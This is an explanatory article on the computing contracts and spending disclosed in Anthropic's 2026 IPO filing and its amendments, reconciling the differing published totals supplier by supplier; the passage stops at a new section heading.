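# Anthropic's computing commitments and research spending, as disclosed in its 2026 IPO filing

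## What the prospectus is and how computing appears in it

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude family of language models. Seven co-founders started it in 2021, and it had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Anthropic needs very large numbers of specialised chips in data centers to develop its models and run them for customers. It rents nearly all of this computing power, or "compute", from other companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

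In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. Until then, outsiders knew about its computing contracts mainly from press releases and leaks. The prospectus showed how much the company had spent on compute and how much it had promised to pay in future. The promised payments reached $900.9 billion in the version of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic has to earn or raise that money, and such large fixed bills may also make it harder for the company to slow its development of AI if it ever judges that safety requires it.

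### The filing and its amendments

Before a US company can sell shares to the public, it must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. For a first sale, it usually does this on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks, its finances and who controls it, for people deciding whether to buy. Anthropic's was 421 pages long, and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, reports having read all of it.

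SEC staff also read a registration statement and send comments, but they do not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor passed judgment on the accuracy of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The threat of lawsuits is mostly what keeps the contents accurate. If a registration statement contains a material untruth or leaves out a material fact, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed it and the banks that underwrote the sale (22 in Anthropic's case). The buyers need not prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company does not have that defense.

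This liability leads a company's lawyers to list every risk they can, since omitting one can get the company into trouble and including an unnecessary one almost never does. By Nolan's count, the risk factors take up about 94 pages. Anthropic's warning there that its revenue might not cover its computing contracts is therefore only weak evidence that management expects this to happen. The amounts and terms given for signed contracts are much more reliable, because anyone with the contract can check them and an error could be expensive.

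Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft on 1 June 2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) reported it the same day. US rules allow confidential submission so that the SEC can comment before competitors see the numbers. Anthropic said in its notice that this gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". Parts of the draft leaked before the company published anything.

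Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. It then had to wait 15 days before it could start presenting the offering to investors (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The financial statements ran to 30 June. Anthropic left the price and the number of shares blank, and the cover carried a warning that the information was "not complete and may be changed".

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. A first amendment usually either answers SEC comments or updates the accounts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, this one updated the accounts, replacing the half-year figures with figures for the nine months to 30 September. The $900.9 billion total comes from *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November. *Amendment No. 3 to Form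 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, added the missing share count and price range, with 825 million shares offered at $70 to $78 each. The offering would raise roughly $58 billion to $64 billion, nearly all of it for the company. By then Nasdaq had approved the shares for listing.

A figure "from the S-1" may come from any of four public versions, which do not all have the same cut-off date. The 2026 figures are unaudited, which is normal for periods shorter than a full year.

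### Compute already used

Compute appears in two places in the filing. The income statement, which lists revenue and costs for a period, counts the compute Anthropic has already used as an expense. Anthropic's agreements to pay for compute later are commitments, most of which appear in the notes and tables that accompany the main financial statements.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, puts the company's computing and infrastructure expense at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. That was a little over half of all operating expenses. Because Anthropic rents its computing capacity, it records the cost mostly in the period when the capacity is available to it. A company that bought its own chips would record an asset and spread the cost over the following years. Anthropic had done little of that by mid-2026, with capital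 spending of only $482 million for the half-year, according to Tully.

The chips are used for training and inference. Training is how a model is made. Engineers run enormous amounts of text and practice problems through the model, and a program adjusts its billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve. A large training run can take weeks or months and earns nothing while it lasts. Inference means running a finished model to answer a request. Each answer costs a little, so the cost of serving customers grows with use.

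The accounts classify computing costs by purpose. Inference for paying customers goes into cost of revenue, which is the cost of delivering what those customers bought. Compute for developing and training models goes into research and development, an operating expense. Research and development also includes some inference, because researchers run models to test them or to generate attempts at a problem for a model to learn from.

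Published accounts of the filing sort these costs in two ways, which makes their figures look contradictory. Franzen's $8.95 billion for compute comes from a breakdown by type of purchase, which also includes staff ($3.15 billion) and sales, marketing and partnerships ($3.17 billion). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) sorts costs by purpose, giving $2.4 billion as cost of revenue and $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. The $9.7 billion can't be compute alone, because it exceeds the $8.95 billion compute total. It is most likely all research and development spending, including salaries.

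Anthropic's October filing reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this is a poor guide to its computing costs because, by Rijo's breakdown, $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares under agreed conditions. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it would have to give noteholders became more valuable, and it had to book the increase as a loss although no cash left the company. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

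### Compute promised for later

A purchase commitment is a contractual promise to buy a stated amount in the future. The buyer usually has no debt to record until the supplier delivers, so most of the amount stays off the balance sheet (the statement of what a company owns and owes on a given day) and appears only in a note to the financial statements. A lease commitment is a promise to pay rent for equipment or buildings. Once the lease begins, the tenant normally records the future rent as a liability and the right to use the equipment or buildings as a matching asset.

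A contract for chips can count as a service or a lease, depending largely on who controls the machines. A customer who takes whatever machines a cloud provider assigns is buying a service, while one who directs the use of particular machines for five years probably has a lease, even if the machines do the same work.

Suppose a company agrees in 2026 to pay $10 billion for computing over five years, at $2 billion a year from 1 January 2027, and can leave without a fee at the end of the second year. Until then it must pay even if it doesn't use the chips, which makes the contract take-or-pay. The first $4 billion is a firm commitment, and the other $6 billion is conditional because the company owes it only if it chooses to stay.

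| Where a reader looks | End of 2026, before delivery | End of 2027, after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Press release at signing | $10 billion | No update |
| Income statement for the year | Nothing | About $2 billion of expense |
| Balance sheet, if the contract is a service | Nothing | Nothing, if the company has paid its bills |
| Balance sheet, if the contract is a lease | Nothing | A liability of about $1.9 billion or $6.9 billion |
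| Note on future payments, firm part only | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Note on future payments, full term | $10 billion | $8 billion |

The lease liability is smaller than the sum of the payments because accountants discount later payments for interest. The figures here assume a rate of 6% a year and rent due each December. The lower figure applies if the company may well leave at the first opportunity, and the higher one if it is reasonably certain to stay. For some leases, accountants also split the yearly cost into depreciation and interest, and normally leave the interest out of the operating result.

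At the end of 2026, then, analysts could correctly put this contract at either $4 billion or $10 billion. The $4 billion figure is the better measure of what the company must pay if its business collapses, while the $10 billion figure is closer to what it plans to spend if things go well. It would be a mistake to add a firm figure for one supplier to a full-term figure for another.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes take-or-pay contracts with Google and Amazon, each with a "true-up" under which Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than a set minimum. In the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Sean also notes that Anthropic left an estimate for additional Google compute from 2028 to 2031 out of its table of obligations. The estimate is larger than the Google minimum, so including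 it would more than double the Google entry.

Estimates of the computing commitments in the October filing differ. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with chip leases added. Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts, 70% of it non-cancellable, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion. The total also depends on the cut-off date. Rijo reports that Anthropic's own total in the first amendment included contracts signed after 30 September, the day the accounts closed.

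### Capacity in gigawatts

Companies often announce computing contracts in gigawatts, with or without a price. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and a data center's capacity in gigawatts is the most electrical power it can draw at any one moment. A one-gigawatt site running at full draw for a year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, roughly as much as 800,000 American homes. Power is a practical unit because a large grid connection can take years to get, while the chips change with each new generation. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists two such agreements, one with Google and the chip company Broadcom for five gigawatts and one with Amazon for up to five, a maximum that Anthropic may never reach.

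The price of a gigawatt of computing capacity depends on the chips, the length of the contract and whether the supplier provides chips at all. Tully puts processors and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data center, so a powered but empty data center should cost about a fifth as much as a fully equipped one of the same capacity.

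## 2023 to September 2026: the contracts signed before the filing

In February 2023 Anthropic announced a cloud partnership with no stated price, capacity or end date. By April 2026 it had promised a single supplier more than $100 billion. Outsiders learned of these deals mainly through press releases, which gave prices for some deals but not for others, including the most expensive ones.

### Google and Amazon in 2023

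Anthropic (2023) announced on 3 February that it had selected Google Cloud, Google's business renting out computing power, as its cloud provider. It would train and run its models there on graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). GPUs, most of which Nvidia makes, began as chips for drawing images and became the standard hardware for AI because they do many simple calculations at once. TPUs are chips that Google designs specifically for AI. Google Cloud (2023) called itself Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider" and said it intended to build large clusters of both kinds of chip for Anthropic.

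In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which had already received $300 million from Google, according to Confino's *What is Anthropic?* (2023). Under the deal, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads", and Anthropic would use Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*. Google expanded its own partnership with Anthropic in November, and Anthropic would now also use Google's latest TPUs for inference (Google Cloud, *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic*, 2023).

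Anthropic now had a preferred provider and a primary one, both of which were investors in the company. Neither had said what Anthropic would pay for computing. The $4 billion was Amazon's investment in Anthropic, so it didn't show how much Anthropic would pay Amazon for chips.

### The first gigawatts, late 2025

In 2025, Anthropic still called Amazon its primary training partner, and the two companies were working on Project Rainier, a cluster of hundreds of thousands of AI chips spread over several US data centers. On October 23 of that year, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs, with "well over a gigawatt" of capacity coming online in 2026. Anthropic valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*.

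That gave outsiders only a rough idea of the contract's size and price. "Tens of billions" could mean $20 billion or $90 billion, and the million chips were a maximum. Neither company said how long the contract would last.

On 18 November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Bowden, *Microsoft and NVIDIA to Invest in Anthropic*, 2025). That was more than six times Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) put the capacity at up to one gigawatt. It is unclear whether the $30 billion pays for the full gigawatt, and the reports from that day give no end date for the deal.

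Anthropic also said in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, working with the data center company Fluidstack. This is harder to classify because the "investment" might be a signed contract or a plan that Anthropic could shrink or drop, and the $50 billion could include construction as well as chips.

### Two deals in April 2026

On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called it "our most significant compute commitment to date". The announcement did not include a price.

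The suppliers disclosed some details that Anthropic's press release had left out. Google Cloud (2026) explained that part of the capacity would reach Anthropic as an ordinary cloud service from Google, and part as Google-designed TPUs that Broadcom would supply. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the SEC the same day, put Broadcom's part at about 3.5 gigawatts. It added that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", and that the parties were talking to "operational and financial partners" about the deployment.

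Two weeks later, on 20 April, Anthropic (2026) announced a new agreement to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. The agreement covers three generations of Amazon's AI chips, from Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option to buy later ones. Amazon said the deal also included tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips, and it expected nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to be running by the end of 2026.

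Because the $100 billion is a minimum and the five gigawatts a maximum, dividing them gives the lowest price consistent with the announcement, $20 billion per gigawatt, which is a poor estimate of the actual price. If Amazon ends up delivering three gigawatts for $110 billion, which would also fit the announcement, the price will be about $37 billion per gigawatt.

On 24 April, Google committed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, with another $30 billion possible, and to support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). TechRepublic's *Anthropic Draws Google's $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal* reported the capacity as five gigawatts over five years, possibly with several more to follow.

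This was probably mostly the 6 April deal with a figure added, rather than new capacity. When Anthropic listed its main computing agreements in May, it included only one with Google for 2027 onwards, "a 5 GW agreement with Google and Broadcom". If it was the same deal, Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts would be part of the 5. Nobody had said so in April, so a reader adding up the news reports could have reached either 5 or 8.5 gigawatts.

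### SpaceX and the contract that another company disclosed

Anthropic needed capacity sooner than most of these contracts would provide it. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April. When it announced the Amazon deal, Anthropic acknowledged that growth in consumer use had hurt reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. The new Google chips would not start arriving until 2027.

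On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The site belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had acquired his AI company xAI in February. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal would provide more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits the same day. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

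The terms came out two weeks later because SpaceX was going public too. Willison (2026) quoted them from the S-1 that SpaceX published on 20 May. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity ramped up. Either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

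The contract was also larger than Anthropic had announced, because it included capacity at a second data center, Colossus II. SpaceX's amended S-1, filed on 1 June, put the total at about 325,000 GPUs, almost 50% more than the announced figure. The amendment also tightened the exit clause, so that it applied only after the first three months.

If the contract runs its full term, Anthropic will pay roughly $45 billion. That is $1.25 billion for each of the 35 months from July 2026 to May 2029, or $43.75 billion, plus reduced fees for the first two months. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as the first three months were over, the contract would end after about six months, and Anthropic would have paid at most $7.5 billion. If it gave notice at any later point, it would owe three more months of fees, or $3.75 billion.

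SpaceX has the same right to leave, and it told investors this was an advantage because it could take the capacity back for its own projects, including Grok, a language model that competes with Claude. The contract Anthropic can most easily leave is therefore also one it could lose at short notice to a competitor. A ten-year contract with a fixed minimum is much more expensive to leave, but it gives the buyer better reason to expect that the chips will remain available.

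The last big announcement before the leak came on 22 July, when AMD (2026), a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, said Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of its MI450 GPUs. Deployment of the first gigawatt would begin in the first half of 2027. Anthropic would acquire some of the chips and rent the rest as capacity, according to Quartz (2026). AMD gave no price. The Next Web's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* mentioned another supplier, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs.

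### What outsiders could add up

In early September 2026, an outsider who wanted to know how much Anthropic had promised to pay for computing had three usable prices:

- more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years
- $30 billion to Microsoft
- about $45 billion to SpaceX, if neither side left early

These come to about $175 billion, a quarter of which was public only because SpaceX had filed its own prospectus. The October 2025 Google deal would add between $20 billion and $90 billion. Also including the full $50 billion Fluidstack plan would bring the total to between $245 billion and $315 billion, though it is doubtful that all of that plan was contractually promised.

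The Google and Broadcom deal of April 2026 had no public price, even though Rao had called it the company's largest commitment so far. The AMD deal had no public price either. At the $20 billion per gigawatt implied by the Amazon announcement, an outsider would have estimated about $120 billion for the five gigawatts from April and the one from October 2025, less than half the true figure.

### The leaked draft of September 2026

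Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus leaked that month. Reuters saw a copy and published the amounts for six partners on 29 September. KSL in Utah ran the story as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

| Partner | Amount in the draft | Payment period | How Anthropic can leave | Price known before the leak |
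|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Not reported | Only if a party defaults | None |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall against the minimum | "Tens of billions" for the 2025 deal, none for the 2026 deal |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google | More than $100 billion |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly on 90 days' notice | About $45 billion |
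| Microsoft | At least $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it | $30 billion |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported | Not reported | None |

The amounts in the table add up to $518.2 billion. Reuters attributed the total to Anthropic, but that figure is so close to the table's sum that it may just be the six entries added together.

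The $518 billion total combines minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft with the maximum for xAI, and Anthropic could avoid most of the xAI amount by giving notice. "At least $518 billion" is therefore correct only if Anthropic keeps the xAI contracts to the end.

Reuters also reported that about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. The entries for Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80% of the total. Anthropic would have owed this amount, plus a few months of xAI fees and whatever part of the AMD deal was binding, even if its business had gone badly. The $413.7 billion alone is more than twice what outsiders could add up from stated prices.

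The prices the companies had announced were accurate, with the Amazon and Microsoft entries both within about 10% of the original announcements. Most of the difference came from two entries for Google's chips, which Anthropic rented from Google and leased through Broadcom. Those entries add up to $272.3 billion, more than half of the draft's total, and before the leak the only public price for any of it was "tens of billions of dollars".

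The Broadcom entry is the most surprising. If it covers the 3.5 gigawatts that Broadcom described in April, the price is about $46 billion per gigawatt, for equipment alone. The same calculation for AMD gives $10 billion per gigawatt, though it divides a minimum dollar commitment by a maximum capacity of two gigawatts. Chips from different makers may well differ in price, but probably not by that much. More likely, the dollar amounts and the gigawatts don't cover the same equipment. For example, Anthropic may have leased more from Broadcom since April, and it may have firmly ordered only part of the AMD capacity.

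The exit terms are also hard to reconcile with Broadcom's April notice, in which Broadcom said Anthropic's use of the capacity depended on its commercial success. This could be read to mean that Anthropic could leave if sales disappointed, but under the draft, neither party could cancel the leases except after a default. The companies may have signed firmer contracts between April and September. Or Broadcom may only have been warning shareholders that a customer in trouble might be unable to pay, not describing a right to leave.

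The draft allowed cancellation of the Microsoft contract only after an "uncured material breach". Sean described a right in the October filing to drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, which may be a form of the same exception or a separate term that Reuters didn't mention. The xAI figure was nearly double the value of the May contract, so Anthropic must have agreed to more capacity over the summer.

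Reuters compared the $518 billion total with Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan. OpenAI expects to share Stargate's cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, whereas Anthropic's commitments were its own. Anthropic's revenue had reached $11.5 billion in a quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). At that pace, $518 billion would be more than eleven years of revenue.

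The draft Reuters saw was probably a later revision of the one Anthropic submitted on 1 June, because it included AMD's commitment to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock, which the two companies announced only on 22 July. The revision's date is unknown, and the total would omit any contracts signed after it.

Whether Anthropic can pay depends heavily on how much falls due each year, which Reuters did not report. The minimums would average about $15 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $5 billion for Microsoft, but payments are unlikely to be even because the Broadcom and AMD capacity would not begin to arrive until 2027. Fluidstack and CoreWeave were not among the six partners, and it was unclear whether Anthropic owed them little or the draft counted them elsewhere. The leak also did not show how the computing was divided between research and customers. When Anthropic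 published the filing on 26 October, the planned spending had risen to as much as $567 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

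## October 2026: what Anthropic had promised to pay, supplier by supplier

The $567 billion was one of several totals circulating within days of the October filing. Others ranged from $475 billion to about $800 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic left the totals blank in its table of obligations. Reporters and analysts therefore added up the contracts themselves, and they didn't all include the same ones.

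### The contracts

The table gives the terms as of 26 October, largest amount first. It leaves out the chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main chips | Does Anthropic owe the money if it doesn't use the capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and other TPU providers | $125 billion to $150 billion (an estimate) | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Google TPUs | Unclear, and the amount depends on delivery and other conditions |
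| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Nvidia GPUs | Only until early 2027, and after that for 90 days from notice |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google TPUs | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon Trainium | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Nvidia GPUs | Yes, for capacity that Microsoft delivers |
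| Nscale | Up to about $44.6 billion | Six years, with chips arriving from late 2027 | Nvidia GPUs | Not reported |
| Lambda | Not reported, perhaps about $40 billion | Not reported | Nvidia GPUs | Not reported |

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the most binding. If Anthropic uses less than $110 billion of Amazon's computing by April 2036, it must still pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

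Anthropic's right to cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered may matter. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was late. It is not clear whether any of that capacity was meant for Anthropic.

The combined amount for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX was $52.9 billion higher than in the draft that leaked in September. SpaceX accounted for $36 billion of the increase and Microsoft for $13.5 billion. Google's minimum had risen by $3.4 billion, and a further change to the contract brought it to $121.3 billion in the amendment of 2 November. Amazon's amount was unchanged from the draft.

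The $120.5 billion figure for SpaceX combines the May contract, worth about $45 billion, with further deals that Anthropic signed through October. According to Zinner, the monthly bill should reach about $3.1 billion once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. At that rate, $120.5 billion would last almost 39 months, so at least some of the newer capacity must be under contract beyond May 2029, when the first contract ends.

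Anthropic can avoid paying most of the headline amount. Neither side can cancel the agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as those periods ended, the last agreement would stop around the end of June 2027. It would then pay at most $3.1 billion a month for the eight months from November 2026, or just under $25 billion in total, which is about a fifth of the headline amount.

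Nscale is a London company that builds data centers and rents out their computing power. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years at Nscale's campus in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic再砸450亿美元，上市前加速“囤算力”*, by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the deal covers about 460 megawatts in the first of three buildings, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips coming online from late 2027. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site in March but withdrew in the summer.

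Nscale, which was preparing its own stock market listing, valued its Anthropic contract at up to about $44.6 billion in its filing. In October the two companies were negotiating a second deal, worth about $45 billion, for the next building, according to 杨's *英伟达支持的Nscale IPO前景获提振*, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic also had the right to negotiate first for the third building.

The Nscale deal is one of the few with both a price and a definite capacity. It works out to roughly $97 billion per gigawatt over six years, while the Amazon announcement in April implied a minimum of $20 billion per gigawatt over ten years. Nvidia's chips may well cost more than Amazon's, but a gap this wide suggests that Anthropic will pay Amazon far more than the minimum if Amazon delivers close to five gigawatts.

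Lambda is a cloud provider whose investors include Nvidia. Published reports on the filing name it as a supplier but don't give an amount, so the $40 billion in the table is a published total minus the other contracts.

Nscale and Lambda both need outside funding to build what they have promised. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "We will require additional capital to fund our business". The West Virginia campus alone would cost about $71 billion to complete, including $47 billion for AI chips. Lambda was trying to raise up to $3 billion before a listing planned for 2027, according to *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (Dina, 2026). If either company fell short, Anthropic might not owe the full amount, but it would lack chips it had planned to use.

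The prospectus does not name every supplier. Akamai, a company best known for speeding up the delivery of websites, disclosed in its own SEC filings a contract with Anthropic for about $11.6 billion. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' documents and found no mention of Akamai in Anthropic's. Anthropic may have thought the contract too small to name, since it is less than 2% of the larger totals.

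Outsiders also can't check much of this against the contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits attached to the filing. It mentions a chip lease and several financing agreements, but none of the big cloud contracts. Anthropic blacked out chip prices and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's funding, which SEC rules allow for information that a company treats as confidential and that is not material to investors.

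### The two blocks of future capacity

Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 and 2027 with the $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity in the table's first row. The contracts behind the $417 billion last from one to 20 years.

The $125 billion to $150 billion is Anthropic's estimate of what it will pay. The final amount depends on how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, what it costs, and whether certain deployment conditions are met. Google is only one of the suppliers included in the estimate, so it would be wrong to add the full amount to Google's $114.5 billion.

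Zinner had earlier cited a report that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years, far more than the $114.5 billion minimum. The older figure might have included some of this later TPU capacity, but Zinner could not establish whether the two figures covered the same agreements.

Forlini's article describes the $417 billion as a deal that Anthropic signed with various providers on 31 December 2025, which is almost certainly a misreading. The only large contract in the table that Anthropic had signed by then was Microsoft's, in November 2025. It signed Google's in March 2026, Amazon's in April, the SpaceX deals from May to October, and Nscale's in August. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* also describes a long series of deals.

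The date probably comes from Anthropic's annual accounts. Its last full financial year ended on 31 December 2025, and companies use a note to their accounts to describe important events after year-end. Such a note would normally describe contracts as signed "subsequent to December 31, 2025", and a reporter working quickly could mistake that for a signing date. This is an inference, because Forlini doesn't quote the sentence. The contracts' signing dates do rule out both a single deal on that day and a total of contracts already in force by then.

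If the $417 billion covers contracts signed after 2025, it should leave out Microsoft's. The other cloud contracts total about $430 billion, slightly more than the $417 billion. None of the contracts in the table with a known length runs for more than ten years, so the $417 billion probably also includes a 20-year commitment, such as a data center lease. Some of the cloud contracts would then have to be missing from it or counted at lower amounts. For example, Anthropic may have prepared the note before its last SpaceX deals.

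Either way, Anthropic had probably promised more than $542 billion to $567 billion in total. That range also isn't comparable with the $518 billion in the September draft, which included Microsoft and Broadcom but not the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031.

### How the October totals fit together

Most of the other totals turn out to be stages in one long addition.

| Item added | Amount | Running total | Published total it matches |
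|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums | $269.4 billion | $269.4 billion | None |
| SpaceX maximum | $120.5 billion | $389.9 billion | Kahn's figure for these four suppliers |
| Nscale and Lambda | About $85.1 billion | About $475 billion | Kahn's "at least $475 billion" for cloud purchases |
| Broadcom chip rent, including interest | About $161.2 billion | About $636 billion | The $637 billion total |
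| TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | $761 billion to $786 billion | None |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Roughly $780 billion to $806 billion | "Roughly $800 billion" |

The running totals down to $389.9 billion use amounts from the filing and match Kahn's exactly. Kahn's $475 billion total also includes Nscale and Lambda, and the $85.1 billion for those two is the difference between $475 billion and $389.9 billion. If Nscale's share is the $44.6 billion in its own filing, Lambda's would be about $40.5 billion. Kahn's total can't include the second Nscale deal at full value, because the two Nscale deals together would come to almost $90 billion, more than the $85.1 billion for both companies.

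The $637 billion figure appears in The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an article credited to "AI-Assisted Editorial Staff". The byline is a poor reason to trust the figure, but readers can check the article's breakdown. It covers seven suppliers and includes about $431 billion in minimum spending and rent, plus about $206 billion in amounts that are maximums or are due only on delivery.

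The three cloud minimums plus the $161.2 billion for Broadcom in the leaked draft come to $430.6 billion. SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda come to $205.6 billion. Both sums match after rounding, so this list of seven suppliers is very likely right, although this assumes Broadcom's amount hasn't changed since the draft. Tully's $630 billion, also for seven contracts, is probably the same list counted slightly differently.

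Forlini reports that Anthropic's rent under its chip leases comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Adding that and the top estimate for later TPU capacity to the $475 billion gives $750.2 billion, which may explain Kahn's higher figure of "as much as $750 billion". The match is close, but this is a guess, because Kahn doesn't show the calculation and mentions adding only chip leases.

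It would also explain why Kahn's total and the $637 billion seem inconsistent on the leases. The $161.2 billion for Broadcom is $36 billion more than the $125.2 billion, and interest could account for the whole difference. Equal quarterly payments totaling $161.2 billion over five years are worth about $125 billion today at an interest rate of roughly 10% a year. That rate is close to the 9% that Rijo reports on the notes Broadcom accepts in place of rent. No published account confirms that the two figures describe the same leases.

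The calculation behind the largest total is the least clear. Mowshowitz put the commitments at "roughly $800b" after a close reading of the filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, used the same figure for TPU and GPU contracts. Adding the later TPU capacity and the AMD purchase to the $636 billion produces that total, but neither writer is known to have used exactly this list. The AMD purchase is the least certain item, because the draft put it at more than $20 billion while The Culled Criterion treated it as optional.

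The best October estimate is that Anthropic would pay around $800 billion if it kept every contract and took all the planned capacity. If its business went badly, it would still owe the $431 billion in minimums and rent, a little under $25 billion to SpaceX, and whatever part of the Nscale, Lambda and AMD deals was binding.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) shows a similar split in mid-November. It lists $671.5 billion of Anthropic contracts, with $441.7 billion marked as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic's own November total of $900.9 billion is larger than any of the October estimates.

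### Moving work between chips

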